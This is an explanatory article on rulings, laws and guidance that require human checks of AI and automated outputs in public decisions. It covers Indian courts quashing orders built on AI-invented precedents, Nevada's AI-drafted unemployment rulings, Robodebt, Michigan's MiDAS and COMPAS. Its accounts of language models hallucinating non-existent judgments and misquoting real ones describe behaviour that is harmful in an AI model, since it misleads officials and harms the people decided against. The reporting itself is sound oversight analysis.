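# Requiring human verification of AI outputs in public decisions: court rulings, guidelines and evidence

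## What does it mean to verify an AI output in a public decision?

Human verification of an AI output means that a person checks the output against its sources, the facts of the case and the law before anyone relies on it. Courts, legislatures and regulators in several countries now require some form of this check when officials, tribunals or judges use AI to decide a person's tax, benefits or legal rights. In December 2025, for example, a tax officer in the Indian state of Gujarat cancelled a firm's tax registration in an order he had drafted with AI. One of the judgments he cited does not exist and two others were irrelevant to the dispute (Kanoi, 2026, *Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments*). He later apologised to the Gujarat High Court and blamed the mistake on inexperience (Thyagarajan, *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*).

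That officer was acting as a quasi-judicial authority, meaning an official or body outside the ordinary courts that decides individual rights or liabilities. Customs commissioners, insolvency tribunals and the referees who hear unemployment appeals are other examples. A person who loses before one of them can usually ask a court for judicial review. The judge then examines whether the official made the decision lawfully, which is mostly a separate question from whether the decision was correct. A firm that owes the tax can still win because the officer ignored its reply or relied on a judgment that no court ever gave.

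A court that finds such a defect often orders a remand, sending the case back for a fresh decision. The Supreme Court of India did so in September 2026, in an appeal over a customs penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on a man accused of passing off natural diamonds as lab-grown. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, Justice Datta (2026) found fake citations in the penalty order, declined to consider the merits, and sent the case to a different officer of the same rank, who may still impose the same penalty.

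### Three kinds of system

What a checker has to look at depends on how the system produced its output.

Some programs apply a fixed rule, such as stopping a payment when a claimant's recorded earnings pass a set limit. Someone has to check carefully, but only once, whether the rule matches the law. The data need checking for each claim, because a lawful rule gives a wrong result if the wages on file belong to someone else. *What is ADM?* (2026), by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, warns that out-of-date data can affect large numbers of people very quickly. ADM is automated decision-making, which need not involve AI. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a business that programs its system to refuse certain payment cards has made the decision itself, in advance, so the refusal does not count as a decision by the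 system.

Predictive scores are harder to check because the event they predict has not happened yet, so no file can confirm them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two examples. COMPAS, whose scores American judges see when deciding on pretrial release and sentences, estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, estimates whether the authorities will remove a child from home over the same period. A reviewer can ask whether the data about the person are correct, how often the score is wrong, and whether anything in the case sets the person apart from those in the past records. The ICO cautions that profiling, the legal term for automated evaluation or prediction of someone's personal traits, always carries a margin of error, and a pattern that holds for most of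 a population may fail for one member of it.

Language models can hallucinate, meaning they produce false material, such as a non-existent judgment, and present it as real. A checker can look up a cited source, but needs to confirm both that it exists and that its text supports the claim. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India examined six authorities that an insolvency tribunal had relied on. Three did not exist. The other three were real judgments, one of them cited under the wrong name, but the tribunal had attributed paragraphs to them that they do not contain. A clerk who typed each citation into a law database and stopped at the first match would have passed at least two of the six. The appeal tribunal did not catch any of the six errors.

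### Four duties that go by one name

"Human review" can refer to at least four duties, and a single benefit claim shows how much they differ. Nevada's employment agency has hired Google to supply a tool that drafts rulings in appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool compares the transcript of a Zoom hearing with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision to a referee, according to *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (Route Fifty, 2025). Suppose a warehouse worker quit after hurting her back, the agency refused her benefits because she had left by choice, and the draft ruling on her appeal upholds the refusal.

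**Signing off.** The referee could simply sign the draft. A signature establishes who answers for the ruling but does little else. It doesn't show whether the referee assessed the draft or rubber-stamped it.

To **check sources and facts**, the referee reads the section of Nevada law that the draft cites and compares the draft's findings with the transcript and the documents. When the agency tried the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not draw on every document, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, told the paper that both faults were now fixed. The omission is the more serious fault because nothing in the draft points to it. If the software skipped a letter from the worker's doctor, the referee would find out only by going through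 the file.

**Reconsidering the decision.** Even if the draft passes that check because the law is right and the doctor's letter is there, the referee may think it gives the injury too little weight. Reconsidering means weighing the evidence afresh, with the freedom to override the draft. This is close to what regulators mean by meaningful human involvement, which is review by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. The ICO wants a reviewer who can change the outcome, is trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and takes account of the data behind the decision. The reviewer must act in every case, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough because the decisions that aren't picked get no human involvement.

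Lack of time is likely to be the main obstacle to verification. Nevada officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes and that human review could add 10 to 30 more, compared with ten minutes to several hours without AI. Half an hour is enough to look up a statute, but it probably leaves little time to reach an independent judgment on an appeal that used to take several hours. The contract with Google requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, so a tool that only just met this requirement would give the referee a wrong draft in one of every ten appeals. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, worried that reviewers might trust the drafts too much. This is known as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

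**Reviewing the decision later, on request.** Suppose the agency had sent out the software's ruling with no referee. The worker would receive a refusal, and a person would look at her case only if she knew she could ask and did. British law gives people a right to such a review of significant automated decisions. The organisation must give them information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they want it, and allow them to contest the result, according to the ICO's *When machines decide can we trust automated decision making* (2025). The original decision still counts as solely automated, which means it was reached with no human involvement, or none that counts in law. The ICO gives the example of a bank's automatic decision on a credit limit, which is solely automated even though a person will look at the case if the customer challenges it.

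Descriptions of the Nevada scheme show how easily these duties are confused. The Nevada Independent says the ruling needs "sign-off" from the referee, while Route Fifty says the referee verifies the software's findings and the relevant law. These are different tasks, and neither requires the referee to reconsider whether the worker should get her money.

### Who makes the rule, and whom it binds

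The phrase "judicial guidelines" also has two senses. In one, a court makes rules for its own judges. *AI Cannot Replace Judicial Verification* (LiveLaw, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh directed judges of the courts below it to verify AI-generated citations before using them in orders. In the other sense, a court gives directions to government bodies. According to the Indian tax-law site TaxGuru, the Gujarat High Court suspected earlier in 2026 that a commissioner had relied on AI-generated citations without reading the judgments, and it considered it appropriate to set parameters for all quasi-judicial authorities that rely on higher courts' rulings.

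Both differ from the instruments that legislatures, regulators and agencies use:

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's rules for its own judges | A senior court | Judges under that court | Discipline within the judiciary; a higher court can also set aside a defective order |
| Court's directions to officials | A court deciding a case | The bodies that the court names | Proceedings for contempt of court, with a fine or prison as the usual penalties |
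| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its terms, usually including agencies | Courts, and a regulator where the statute provides for one |
| Regulator's guidance | A regulator | Nobody directly | The regulator enforces the statute, and the guidance shows how it reads the statute |
| Internal instructions | Senior officials of an agency | The agency's staff | Supervision and discipline; outsiders usually cannot enforce them |

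A rule can move from one row to another. After the tax officer's order came to light, the Gujarat tax department told its staff to verify AI-generated case law from primary sources, an instruction summarised in Taxo.online's *GST Cancellation Order Based on AI-Generated Non-Existent Case Laws Set Aside* (2026). Two days later the High Court wrote the department's instructions into its own order, without changing the wording, and warned that any breach would be contempt of court.

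The UK Parliament amended the provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) in the Data Protection Act so that, since 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Those provisions cover law enforcement, and the UK GDPR, the general data protection regime, has the same wording. The legislation leaves largely to guidance what counts as meaningful, and that guidance is still unsettled. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft, which the regulator describes as its interpretation of the law and as groundwork for a statutory code. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Six weeks later, the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still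 listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. An agency that departs from the draft breaks no rule by doing so, but it risks a court reading the statute as the regulator does.

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court of India set aside the tribunal's order but wrote that only public policy and enforceable regulations could resolve the wider problem of controlling AI.

### What written policies ask for

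Policies on human oversight were already common before the cases of invented judgments described here. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, published a survey of 41 such policies in 2022. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned disputed American risk tools, either criminal justice scores such as COMPAS or the Allegheny County child welfare score. Green sorted the policies by what they require the human to do.

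Twenty of the 41 documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions. The best known, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are legal or similarly significant. Fourteen documents stress human discretion: officials may use the score as long as they remain free to depart from it. The company behind COMPAS, for instance, advised agencies to encourage staff to use their professional judgment and override the computed risk where appropriate. The remaining seven, including a Washington State law on government use of facial recognition, require human input to be "meaningful", but none defines this precisely. Green found three recurring elements in these seven: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information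 instead of depending on the output.

These policies would mean different things for the referee in the warehouse worker's appeal. A restriction on solely automated decisions, read literally, might require only a signature, which is one of Green's complaints about such laws. A policy that stresses discretion lets the referee override the draft but doesn't require the referee to look for a reason to do so. A policy that demands meaningful input comes closest to requiring reconsideration.

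The survey has aged in two respects. British law now includes the word "meaningful" in a definition of solely automated decisions, so the law fits two of Green's categories. Green's examples are also mostly risk scores and face matches, where the worry was that an official would follow a bad prediction. Checking whether a cited judgment exists is a narrower task, and a reviewer with full discretion, good training and a sound grasp of the system can still get the answer wrong by not looking the judgment up.

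## Why did courts begin to demand human checks on automated decisions?

Courts dealt with automated decisions before officials had language models to draft their orders. In the 2010s, governments in Australia and the United States used much simpler software to reclaim welfare payments, accuse people of fraud, score defendants and rate teachers. These programs could not make up a court judgment, and they mostly calculated what their designers wanted. People went to court because the calculation had no basis in law, or because they learned of it too late or had no way to check it. A human check would have fixed some of these faults, but not all.

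### Robodebt and the trouble with averages

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sought to recover benefits that the government believed it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. Claimants report their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, and their payment goes down as their earnings go up. The tax office's income figures covered longer periods. The scheme used income averaging to spread those figures evenly over the fortnights, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains.

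Suppose a labourer earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and lives on benefits for the other 13. He truthfully reports no earnings while he is claiming. Tax office records show that he earned A$26,000 over the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so he appears to have had A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight he was on benefits. If his benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a simplified rate), the system will calculate that he owes 13 times A$500, or A$6,500, when he actually owes nothing.

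Averaging does no harm to someone who earned the same amount all year, but people on benefits are unlikely to have done so, since many claim because they have just lost a job or cannot get regular hours. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported on the method to a later public inquiry, points out that it also suits students badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

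Deanna Amato brought the test case. Centrelink had averaged her income for the 2012 financial year and decided that she owed A$2,754. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), it wrote to her at an old address, added a 10% penalty when she did not reply, and then took her tax refund, although she did not know the debt existed. In November 2019, about a week before the hearing, the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure were unlawful. Justice Davies made orders by consent. According to The Canberra Times' *Government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the orders set out how Centrelink had averaged her income and recorded that nobody could have been satisfied that she owed the amount claimed. Because both sides had agreed to the orders, the judge did not have to rule on a defence of the scheme.

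A human check would have helped Amato only up to a point. An officer might have noticed that she had not answered any letters and looked for a newer address. But an officer who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct, because it only involved dividing a year's income by 26. The officer's approval would not have made the debt lawful, since a yearly total does not prove what she earned in a particular fortnight. To avoid an unlawful debt, the officer would have had to refuse to use the average, or get payslips or her employer's records first.

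Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission into the scheme, concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", a phrase the government repeated in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says she also found that the automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm. Averaging made the debts unlawful, but the absence of staff from the process probably explains how a case like Amato's could go from an unanswered letter to a seized tax refund without anyone asking why she had not replied.

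The concession in Amato's case covered one debt. A class action on behalf of some 648,000 people dealt with the others. The government settled it in November 2020, agreeing to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and pay A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* notes that when the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, it also declared, with some qualifications, that debt decisions were invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data. The declaration therefore does not cover a debt that other evidence, such as payslips, also supported.

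After the royal commission reported, the claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Legal and administrative costs bring the total for the new settlement to as much as A$548.5 million, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. The lawyers running it expected to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, so the compensation averages A$3,800 each.

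### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Michigan used much the same arithmetic to accuse people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency relied on MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find claimants who had hidden their earnings and to penalise them. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the process as the claimants alleged it, since the case had not yet gone to trial.

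By that account, MiDAS averaged a person's wages over a quarter and assigned the average to every week in it. If the result did not match what the claimant had reported, the system sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account, including a question about whether the person had intentionally given false information. MiDAS classified anyone who chose the wrong answer, or did not reply within ten days, as a fraudster by default. Because it looked back six years, many people had stopped using their accounts and never saw the questionnaire. Claimants had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount. They had 30 days to appeal, counted from a letter that sometimes went to the wrong address and did not explain what they were accused of.

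In December 2014, nine months after Grant Bauserman's benefits ended, the agency notified him that he had misled it and owed US$19,910. He protested through the agency's website before the deadline, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It eventually reviewed the information he had sent, declared its findings void in September 2015 and returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

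The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting its computer system, MiDAS, decide fraud cases in August 2015 and later reviewed its earlier fraud findings. The agency's final figures, published in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed and allow a rare comparison between decisions made with and without human involvement. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed 85% of them. The other 22,589 had gone from the computer to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. The 93% figure often cited in accounts of MiDAS comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

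The cases were not assigned at random, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how many errors investigators prevented. The cases that went to an investigator may have contained stronger evidence of fraud from the start, in which case the second figure would have been lower than the first even if the investigators had done nothing useful. The figures may also understate the investigators' effect, because the review covered only people who had received a penalty and left out any claimant whom an investigator cleared in 2014.

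A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. Most reversals involved people who had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone. The fraud findings against them were still seriously wrong, because fraud depends on intent and averaged wages cannot show what someone intended.

The comparison does show that involving a person did not guarantee a sound decision, since more than four in ten of the investigators' cases failed on review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives a reason. By May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since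 disallowed. So in about a third of the rechecked cases, an employee had handled the file and the finding still relied on averaged wages. The employees may not have been careless, because averaging was the agency's own method and someone who applied it faithfully would have reached the same wrong result as the computer.

Michigan eventually changed both the procedure and the formula. A law signed on the last day of 2016 bars penalties based on a "computer identified discrepancy" unless a person in the agency has examined evidence of an intentional violation, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2016). That law alone would have let an employee examine averaged wages and approve the penalty, but the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 421.54* also requires the agency to have the employer's week-by-week wage figures before it can find fraud based on unreported earnings,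 for benefit years beginning on or after 1 May 2017. The agency accepted similar terms when it settled a federal lawsuit in early 2017. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), it also promised to send fraud findings by post as well as email, and to delay collecting money while an appeal was pending.

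Those changes did not help people who had already lost money. Bauserman and others sued for damages, arguing that the state had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to be heard. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court voted four to three to let the claim go ahead. The majority held that people can claim money from the state when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. Justice Viviano dissented because he thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The state settled for US$20 million three months later, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bauserman's allegations never went to trial, but the state acknowledged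 that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, as Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports.

Claimants who sued the agency's supervisors personally had less success. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed one claim to continue because the claimants had alleged that they lost property without adequate notice or a prior hearing. By 2023 the remaining claimants had to show that the procedures violated clearly established law. They could not, so the supervisors won, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

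In both lawsuits, the constitutional complaint was about the lack of notice and a hearing. If an investigator had reviewed every MiDAS finding without contacting the claimants, the agency could have called its decisions human, but Bauserman would still have lost his tax refund before anyone had listened to him.

### Risk scores in the courtroom

In Australia and Michigan, software had made the decision itself, whereas Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected to a score that a judge had only taken into account.

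Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. It also warned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The judge still mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. The sentences added up to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

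Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information and on his own circumstances. The tool's developer treats the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The scores also compare a defendant with a group. Wisconsin's corrections department explained that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even without ever having committed a violent offence. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, but the court accepted this as a way to make the scores more accurate.

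In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent. On secrecy, the court thought it enough that Loomis could see his scores and check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as how often the police had arrested him. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

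Every sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must now contain written cautions. Judges must be told that the weighting is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. They must also be told that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its designers made it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

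These conditions amount to a duty to reconsider, and Loomis's case suggests how hard that duty is to enforce. The judge had cited the "risk assessment tools" as one of the reasons for refusing probation. After Loomis complained, the same judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without them, and the Supreme Court accepted this. It may well have been true, but it is hard to see how a defendant could disprove it. Slobogin, a legal scholar, told ProPublica that a high score will in practice make a minimum sentence or release much less likely, whatever warnings come with it (*State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, republished by Urban Milwaukee).

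### Teachers who could not check their ratings

Many people took part in the Houston school district's decisions. Between 2011 and 2015, the district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher has raised pupils' test results. The program compares the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the Texas average, then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. If a teacher's pupils progressed 3 points less than average and the standard error was 1.2, the score would be −2.5. A score below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories.

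For a time, these ratings made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It never came close to that goal, but it parted with between 20% and 25% of them in each of three successive school years.

Texas law gave a teacher facing dismissal a hearing before an examiner, a representative, cross-examination of witnesses and a final argument to the board of trustees. But none of these people could see how EVAAS had calculated the teacher's score, because SAS would not disclose its methods to the teachers or the district. The district admitted that it did not verify the scores or pay anyone else to do so. It also conceded that teachers could not reproduce the scores themselves. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher would get.

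In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas asked whether anyone could confirm that SAS had used the right pupils' results to calculate teachers' scores and that its software had worked properly. This was a separate question from whether test results are a good measure of teaching. A typing mistake or a fault in the code could lead to a teacher losing their job, and the district acknowledged that mistakes could occur. The court refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim, finding that they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

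That ruling let the claim go to trial but did not decide it. The district then settled. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge those scores, and to pay US$237,000 in legal fees, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*.

The Texas court knew of Loomis's case and described the score in it as not determinative. The Houston scores mattered more, since the district had sent four teachers letters saying the board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them because of a lack of student progress or low value-added scores. Loomis could also check the answers that went into his score, though not their weighting. Still, the two courts differed in how much secrecy they would tolerate. The Texas ruling is more useful for human verification because a hearing examiner cannot verify a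 score without the data and the method, even with full legal power to reject it.

### Which faults can a human check cure?

These disputes involved several separate legal faults, and adding a human reviewer would fix only some of them.

| Legal fault | Example | Effect of a human check |
|---|---|---|
| No legal authority for the result | Robodebt debts based solely on averaged income | None, unless the reviewer rejects the formula or obtains the missing evidence |
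| Improper delegation | A judge who lets a risk score settle the sentence | Cures the fault if the official really decides; a signature does not |
| Failure to consider the individual case | A MiDAS fraud finding that ignored the claimant's intent | Cures the fault if the reviewer looks at the person's own circumstances |
| No intelligible reasons | A Houston teacher's rating | Helps only if someone can explain the result to the person and show how to test it |
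| No notice or hearing | The seizure of Bauserman's tax refund | None, unless the person learns of the case and can answer it first |

Improper delegation is the fault that human checks address most directly. When a statute gives a power to a particular official, that official normally cannot pass it to someone else without permission. Similarly, if a judge sentences people solely by a software-generated score, the score's developer has in effect taken over a power that the law gave to the judge. None of the rulings above depends on this ground, but the rule that a COMPAS score may not be determinative also keeps the decision with the judge.

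Even the right official can fail to consider the individual case. A judge might think hard about a COMPAS score and adopt it for reasons that seem good, yet be unable to say how the defendant differs from others with the same history. To see those differences, the reviewer needs the file and the time to read it. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases. That figure is a rough guide to how often reviewers should find a reason to depart from a score, and an office that never does is probably not examining individual cases.

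A reviewer who sees one file at a time would struggle to notice that a formula is unlawful. The labourer's A$1,000 a fortnight looks like an ordinary wage, and nothing in the file shows that the figure is false. Someone could have found the problem far more easily by testing the formula on a few people with irregular work before the scheme began, and by asking a lawyer whether a yearly average could prove a fortnightly debt. Whoever does that check needs the power to stop the whole system, which a caseworker does not have.

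## What have Indian courts ordered officials to do with AI-generated material?

India is probably the fullest example of judges requiring government officers to verify AI output, partly because of how the country settles tax disputes. An officer who believes that a firm owes goods and services tax (GST) sends it a show-cause notice, which sets out the allegations and asks for a reply. The officer then decides the dispute in a written order that, much like a judgment, contains findings of fact and cites earlier rulings. A language model asked to draft such an order may well cite a ruling that does not exist. The firm can challenge the order in its state's High Court, which can quash it, ending its legal effect.

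### Tax officers before the High Courts

In February 2026, lawyers for the company Marhabba Overseas told the Gujarat High Court that they could not trace several judgments cited in an order against their client. An additional commissioner of central GST had made the order in September 2025. According to caalley, a website for Indian accountants, the commissioner had also attributed rulings to the Gujarat High Court that came from the Supreme Court or elsewhere.

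In an example from TaxGuru, the commissioner cited a Gujarat High Court judgment involving Rajasthan State Chemical Works in the part of the order about whether the company had had a fair chance to respond. The case at that reference is a Supreme Court ruling on the meaning of "manufacturing process" and has nothing to do with fair hearings, but only someone who opened and read it would have noticed.

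The company's lawyers asked the court for guidelines to stop officers from relying blindly on AI. Tax Heal's *Judicial Warning* names Justice Supehia as one of the two judges. Six months later, in the Faiz Enterprise case described below, Justice Supehia sat on the bench that made a set of AI instructions binding on Gujarat's state tax officers.

In a case before the High Court shared by Punjab and Haryana, which did not depend on a fake precedent, tax officers in Amritsar had sent a company called SRO India a notice that still contained drafting notes. Taxo's *AI Has No Statutory Authority* (2026) reports that the notes in the notice, dated 2 February 2025, included the phrases "make it lethal" and "add OIO version", along with suggestions to strengthen the text with case law, rebuttals and findings. (An OIO is an order-in-original, the officer's first decision in a dispute.) The company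 argued that the officer had let an AI tool do the work and had never considered the facts. The state's lawyer replied that someone had uploaded the AI passages by accident, but this did not explain what the officer had done before sending the notice.

The High Court quashed the notice and everything that followed from it on 7 July 2026. Bar and Bench's *P&H High Court sets aside GST notice which contained AI suggestions* reports that the judges said the law expects an officer to examine the facts and think about them before issuing a notice. The officer had relied "primarily" on an AI tool, and the judges held that the statute does not permit using one to prepare and issue a notice. The tax authority may still make a fresh order if an officer examines the facts independently.

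Read literally, this ruling goes well beyond requiring verification. It would bar an AI-drafted notice even if an officer had checked every figure and citation and found them correct. That is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement five days earlier that it did not object to the rightful use of AI, or with the Gujarat instructions, which let officers use AI for research. The word "primarily" allows a narrower reading, under which officers may use AI as long as they do most of the thinking. It is unclear how a court would measure that, especially since most documents won't contain the officer's prompts.

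### The Supreme Court and the six authorities

The Supreme Court's rule comes from an insolvency dispute between private parties. Jammu and Kashmir Bank had lent money to a company that defaulted, and Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed the loans. The bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against Essel, and the tribunal did so on 28 August 2024. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed. She argued that a corporate restructuring had moved Essel's liabilities to another company, and that the bank had given up the guarantee because a renewed loan letter from 2017 did not mention it. The appeal tribunal rejected both arguments in September 2025 and repeated the list of precedents that the first tribunal had used.

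At the Supreme Court, Singh's lawyer opened by telling the judges that those precedents were fake. Justices Narasimha and Aradhe then looked up all six themselves. Their findings appear in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026):

| Authority the tribunal relied on | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure* | The reference leads to a real judgment with a different name, *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*; the quoted paragraph does not exist |
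| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India* | Correct citation; the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate* | No such judgment |
| *V.S. Dempo & Co. v. Reliance Communications* | No such judgment |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* | Correct citation; the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India* | No such judgment |

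The bank swore in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited any of these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. Opposing lawyers normally check each other's citations, but when a tribunal does its own research after the hearing, the parties may first see the cases in the decision, too late to object to them.

The judges laid down a general rule, although they could have decided the case on the ground that the tribunal's reasons were bad. They held that a decision that relies on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material had a direct or an indirect bearing on it. A court must set aside such a decision even if only "an iota" of fake or hallucinated material entered the process. The judges compared fake precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal in 1984, because nobody notices the damage until it is catastrophic.

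The court also said that an advocate who cites an unverified AI-generated judgment commits misconduct, and that a judge who relies on a fake one is guilty of a serious lapse. It told the Bar Council of India, which regulates advocates, to set up a committee to write a guiding principle and set the discipline for breaching it. It ordered nothing comparable for tribunal members, although according to the bank, no advocate had cited the fake cases in this dispute.

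The judges began their judgment by calling for "a human in the loop at every stage", so that courts could use AI without giving up any control over their decisions. They did not define that phrase or say what the human must do at each stage. The members of two tribunals had already dealt with this case, so humans were in the loop in the ordinary sense, yet both decisions still had to be set aside. The only part of the commitment with a stated consequence is the much narrower requirement that someone confirm that each precedent exists and contains the words attributed to it.

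The judges did not settle who must do the verifying. They remarked that courts trust lawyers when lawyers cite precedents, and pointed to the hardship if a court had to authenticate every one. They seem to have expected lawyers to verify what they cite and judges to verify what they find themselves.

The Supreme Court set aside both decisions and sent the bank's application back to the first tribunal, to be decided preferably within two weeks. In the meantime, the parties had to leave things as they were. The judges did not require different tribunal members to hear the case.

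### A diamond penalty

Two months later the Supreme Court applied the same rule to a customs officer. On 8 October 2025, the Additional Commissioner of Customs in Surat had fined Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya about 4.25 billion rupees (425 crore) after finding that he had declared natural diamonds as lab-grown to pay a lower tariff. Gadiya appealed to the Gujarat High Court, which dismissed the appeal on 20 January 2026, a month before it heard Marhabba's complaint about invented citations. Justice Datta does not record whether Gadiya had raised the point there.

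He raised it in the Supreme Court, and the judges again checked for themselves. They found that some of the judgments the commissioner had relied on did not exist or had fake citations. Others existed but did not lay down the principle the commissioner had drawn from them, which the judges also attributed to AI hallucination.

The rule in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* mostly addresses judges and advocates, though at one point the court also mentions decisions by "an adjudicating authority". Extending the rule to a customs commissioner, a government employee who imposes penalties on the government's behalf, was an important step. Justice Datta did so in a four-page order without discussing how a commissioner differs from a judge. The government's lawyer did not contest the outcome, so the judges heard no argument for treating an officer more leniently than a tribunal. They mentioned that the court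 had published draft regulations on AI in courts. They accepted that AI can speed up decisions as an assistive tool, but thought it dangerous to let it do more.

The case now goes to another officer of the same rank, which makes the remand stricter than the one in the insolvency case. A new officer is more likely to examine the diamonds, whereas the one who imposed the penalty would be tempted to impose it again with better citations. The judges left any discipline of the original commissioner to the authority that appoints customs officers.

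### How Gujarat's instructions became a court order

The Supreme Court told officials what would happen to their orders if they relied on fake precedents, but gave them no procedure for detecting or avoiding fakes. Gujarat's state tax officers got such a procedure in August 2026, through the case of Faiz Enterprise, whose tax registration a probationary officer had cancelled with the help of AI.

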